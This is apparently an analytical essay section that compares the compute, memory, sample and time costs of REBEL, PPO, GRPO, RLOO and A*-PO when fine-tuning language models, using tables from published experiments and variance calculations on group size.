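Training uses prompts, generated responses, reward queries, gradient steps, time and memory, and a method can use less of one but more of another. For the same number of prompts, PPO usually needs half as many responses and reward queries as REBEL, because it generates one response per prompt instead of two. PPO can still take longer because it also trains a value network.

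REBEL's best-supported advantage is that it takes less time than PPO. It uses less memory than PPO only when responses are short, at least in the published implementations. It trains on only two responses per prompt, but other losses work about as well with two.

Gao and colleagues measured learning speed only for image generation, where they compared rewards after equal numbers of reward queries and gradient updates. For summarisation, they measured time and peak memory per batch, but not how many responses or hours each method needed to reach a given win rate. They also plotted reward score against KL divergence from the initial model for the 2.8B REBEL and PPO models over 8,000 gradient updates, with equal samples per update. Towards the end of training, the two models had similar reward scores and KL divergence.

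### The image experiment

A *consistency model* turns random noise into an image in a few steps. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned one on 45 prompts, each naming a common animal. The reward came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that predicts people's ratings of images on a scale of 1 to 10. They compared REBEL with a baseline they call PPO, a policy gradient method that uses PPO's clipping but has no value network.

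REBEL's reward rose faster early in training, but the two methods ended about level, so REBEL saves reward queries only if training stops before the plateau. Both methods learned to turn plain pictures into artistic drawings, which the predictor rates highly. Each curve averages three runs, which give only a rough idea of the spread.

REBEL and PPO also had different settings, so the experiment compares two tuned configurations and doesn't isolate the effect of the regression loss. REBEL's learning rate was 0.0003 and PPO's was 0.0001, and a rate three times as high can speed up early training by itself. Gao and colleagues tried four rates from 0.0001 to 0.001, so PPO's was the lowest they tried, and an even lower one might have suited it better. PPO made two passes over each batch of images and REBEL made one. PPO's clip range was 0.0001, so the gradient on a sample could vanish after its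 probability ratio changed by 0.01 per cent, though how strict that is depends on how the code scales an image's log-probability.

### Time and memory in summarisation

For the 2.8B summarisation models, Gao and colleagues timed generation and policy updates on A6000 GPUs, averaging over 100 batches of 512 prompts. REBEL was faster and used less memory than PPO and than RLOO with four responses per prompt. RLOO with two responses and iterative DPO needed about as much time and memory as REBEL, while REINFORCE and ordinary DPO needed less.

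REBEL's saving over four-sample RLOO comes mostly from generating half as many responses per batch (1,024 instead of 2,048). This counts as better sample efficiency only if the two methods produce equally good summaries. The only evidence that they do is their similar win rates at 6.9B, but those win rates come from different papers, and the saving was measured on 2.8B models.

The comparison with PPO is stronger because the figures for resource use and win rates come from the same 2.8B models. PPO was slower even though it needs only one response per prompt.

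### Training on competition mathematics

Brantley and colleagues compared A*-PO, which estimates the normalising constant in advance, with three other methods and reported the total hours for each complete training run. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset for 25 passes, using four H100 GPUs and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In the table, memory is the peak share of available memory used, and MATH500 is a test of 500 problems. The last column averages MATH500 with three other sets of mathematics problems.

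| Model | Method | Hours | Memory (%) | KL from initial model | MATH500 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO | 10.84 | 42.64 | 0.151 | 57.0 | 32.4 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 15.01 | 42.19 | 0.091 | 58.0 | 33.5 |
| 1.5B | REBEL | 10.33 | 63.34 | 0.098 | 57.8 | 33.2 |
| 1.5B | A*-PO | 6.92 | 41.59 | 0.069 | 57.8 | 33.6 |
| 3B | PPO | 13.59 | 54.95 | 0.111 | 65.8 | 37.8 |
| 3B | GRPO | 18.26 | 49.75 | 0.102 | 66.0 | 38.6 |
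| 3B | REBEL | 12.88 | 74.32 | 0.099 | 67.0 | 39.8 |
| 3B | A*-PO | 8.78 | 49.28 | 0.082 | 66.2 | 38.9 |
| 7B | PPO | 20.53 | 92.81 | 0.133 | 74.4 | 48.7 |
| 7B | GRPO | 20.15 | 77.82 | 0.172 | 73.2 | 49.1 |
| 7B | REBEL | 14.67 | 98.77 | 0.124 | 74.6 | 50.2 |
| 7B | A*-PO | 11.01 | 76.57 | 0.078 | 76.2 | 50.3 |

With the 7B model, REBEL took 27 per cent less training time than GRPO and 29 per cent less than PPO, while A*-PO took 25 per cent less than REBEL. The methods were about equally accurate. Their MATH500 scores ranged from 73.2 to 76.2, and a score near 75 has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the differences could be due to chance. With the two smaller models, REBEL took only 5 per cent less training time than PPO.

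Generating fewer responses didn't always make a method faster. PPO generated the fewest but took the longest with the 7B model. Over 25 passes, it generated 187,500 responses, compared with 247,500 for A*-PO (including 60,000 in advance) and 375,000 each for GRPO and REBEL.

Since GRPO and REBEL generated the same number of responses, REBEL's lead of five and a half hours probably comes from the time spent on updates. Brantley and colleagues note that GRPO made twice as many updates as A*-PO. The listed settings suggest that GRPO's mini-batches held 128 responses and REBEL's held 128 pairs, so GRPO would also have made twice as many updates as REBEL. REBEL also processed two responses at a time on each GPU, while GRPO processed one. GRPO could use different settings, so the gap isn't strong evidence that the regression loss makes training faster.

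REBEL and GRPO were nearly the same algorithm in this experiment. REBEL ran with η = 1,000, which is large enough to make its update almost identical to that of two-sample RLOO. GRPO with two responses is also close to RLOO, because when one answer is right and the other wrong, its normalisation produces the same two equal and opposite advantages for every problem. We would therefore expect similar accuracy, apart from small effects of GRPO's clipping and penalties.

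Brantley and colleagues gave GRPO only two responses per prompt, far fewer than many reasoning runs use. They left out RLOO because the 2024 REBEL paper reported that REBEL beat it. Five of the seven authors also worked on REBEL, so the comparison isn't an independent test of REBEL, though they mainly wanted to show that A*-PO did better.

### Why REBEL used more memory

REBEL had the highest peak memory at every model size. Its loss on a pair depends on the log-probabilities of both responses, and Brantley and colleagues' code processed the two together, while the other methods processed one response at a time. Backpropagation stores intermediate results for every token, so a second response roughly doubles that part of the memory.

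REBEL used less memory than PPO in summarisation and more in mathematics because the responses differed in length. A second 53-token summary takes less memory than PPO's value network. In the mathematics runs, responses could reach 1,024 tokens, and the stored results took more memory than the value network. The value network also grows with the policy, which is consistent with REBEL's excess memory use over PPO falling from 21 percentage points at 1.5B parameters to 6 at 7B.

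REBEL ran out of memory with a context of 16,384 tokens, even when training a 1.5B model on eight H100 GPUs. In the same experiment, PPO took 88 hours, GRPO 90 and A*-PO 49, and all three reached similar accuracy.

The paired loss doesn't require this much memory. The two-pass calculation for centred groups also works for a pair, and it backpropagates through one response at a time. It adds one forward pass per response, which would increase the update's computation by about a third, since a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. The first step after each round of generation doesn't need the extra pass, because the log-ratios are still zero. REBEL's failure at long context was therefore due to the implementation, though avoiding it would reduce REBEL's speed advantage.

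### How often a pair carries a signal

When the reward is 1 or 0, a pair helps to improve the policy only if one answer is right and the other wrong. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1−p). At p = 0.1 it is 18 per cent, so 82 per cent of pairs give no direction for improvement. (After the first gradient step, tied pairs can still restrain changes, but hardly at all with η = 1,000.)

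*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general formula. A group of G responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G:

| Success rate | Pair | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% or 99% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

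Even in a group as large as eight, every response will be wrong 43 per cent of the time if the success rate is 10 per cent. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses a case like this to argue against giving every question the same number of responses.

Large groups look better in the table because it doesn't account for the number of responses they need. Sixteen responses can cover eight problems in pairs or one problem in a group of 16. At p = 0.1, the eight pairs include 1.44 mixed pairs on average, while the single group has an 81 per cent chance of being mixed. Pairs therefore provide a signal on more problems from the same number of responses.

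A large group makes up some of this by giving a better baseline. If the rewards have variance σ², the difference between a response's reward and its RLOO baseline has variance

σ² ( 1 + 1/(G−1) ) = σ² G/(G−1).

If most of the noise in the gradient comes from differences between individual responses, the noise variance for a fixed total number of responses is proportional to G/(G−1), where G is the number of responses per prompt. This factor is 2 for pairs, 1.14 for groups of eight and 1.07 for groups of 16. Pairs therefore need about 1.9 times as many responses as groups of 16 to reach the same precision, and those responses cover 15 times as many prompts. The calculation leaves out variation between prompts, which favours pairs.

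Group size has a second effect in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* derives that a group needs about 1/(8εp(1−p)) responses for the average update to come within a fraction ε of its large-group size. Coming within 10 per cent takes about 14 responses at p = 0.1 and 126 at p = 0.01. With a group of two at p = 0.1, the average update is 30 per cent of its large-group size. REBEL doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the average size of its first step doesn't depend on the group size.

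There is also some theoretical support for spreading responses over more prompts. If every response takes the same compute, a bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) strongly favours new prompts over extra responses to old ones. Extra responses are more useful when prompts are long, because the model can process a prompt once and reuse the result. The best number of responses per prompt then grows as the 2/3 power of the ratio between the compute needed to process the prompt and the compute needed to generate a response. That ratio is small for short maths questions with long answers.

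### Two responses or many

The strongest experimental support for sampling only two responses per prompt comes from *It Takes Two* (Wu and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, GRPO with two responses per prompt kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of GRPO with 16, while using 12.5 per cent of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time. REBEL's loss is therefore not the only one that works with so few responses.

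Using small groups of responses can make training less stable and lower scores. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that training fluctuated rapidly with two responses per group and was steadier with four or eight. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a search agent, cutting the group from five responses to three lowered the score by 0.9 points. The paper attributes the drop to groups in which all the responses succeeded or all failed.

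The results differ mostly because efficiency can be measured per prompt or per unit of computation. Models learn faster per prompt with larger groups of responses, but small groups often do better at first for the same amount of computation. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7B models and found that 32 gave the lowest test loss for the same number of distinct prompts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 responses per prompt with 64 and found that models learned much faster per training example with 64, but used computation more efficiently early on with 5. Both settings reached similar final levels.

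Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested group sizes from 8 to 2,048, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. The best size rose with the total number of responses and then levelled off. With small groups, the model improved quickly but reached a plateau sooner. On problems that the initial model solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, the best size reached 512. It was smaller on problems with success rates of at most 6.25 per cent, where large groups used many responses on problems that the model never solved.

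Cheng and colleagues argue that large groups help because they reduce interference, in which training on some problems makes the model worse at others. With the same amount of computation, larger groups improved performance more evenly across problems. My variance calculation above leaves out this effect because it treats each gradient separately.

The experiments didn't include pairs, but the trend suggests that pairs work well in short runs and limit performance in long ones. Losing about 2 per cent to use only an eighth of the responses is worthwhile when computation is scarce, but less attractive to a developer who has enough for the full run and wants the best final model.

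Allocating responses selectively across prompts can also work better than reducing them equally for every prompt. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) first generates a few responses to each prompt, then allocates the remaining responses to the informative prompts. It reached a target accuracy with up to 1.9 times fewer responses than GRPO. With a 1.5B model, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) scored 0.345 with adaptive allocation and 0.318 when every prompt got 8 responses instead of 16, and the adaptive version took less time.

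Another option is to generate many responses and train on a few. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) selects the responses whose rewards vary most, and reached 99 per cent of GRPO's peak performance 1.7 to 3.0 times faster than GRPO did. REBEL applies the same idea when it pairs the best and worst of five responses. If each response is right with probability p = 0.1, five responses include both a right and a wrong answer 41 per cent of the time, so the best-and-worst pair is 2.3 times as likely as a random pair to give a useful update.

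The gain per hour depends on how long generation takes. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half of GRPO's training time with a 1.5B model, and that generation time was roughly proportional to the number of responses. If generation takes half the training time with random pairs, sampling five responses per prompt instead of two would raise the total time by 75 per cent and give 1.3 times as many useful updates per hour. If generation takes 80 per cent of the time, the gain almost disappears.

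### Reusing old responses

Training several times on the same responses reduces the amount of generation but not the number of gradient steps. If generation takes half the time, using every response four times instead of once would cut the total time by about 38 per cent. Gao and colleagues made four passes over each batch when they used REBEL for summarisation, but they didn't report how the result changed with the number of passes. The settings for Brantley and colleagues' runs imply a single pass.

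The best evidence for reusing samples comes from Ritter and colleagues, whose OAPL coding model matched DeepCoder with about a third as many training responses. They counted responses rather than GPU-hours, so the result doesn't show that training used a third of the compute. The two training recipes also differed in ways other than DeepCoder's use of fresh samples.

The result supports regression on old responses, but it doesn't measure how well REBEL's paired loss works with them. A direct test would train REBEL and two-sample RLOO on the same pairs, vary the number of passes over those pairs, and count the responses and hours needed to reach the same accuracy.
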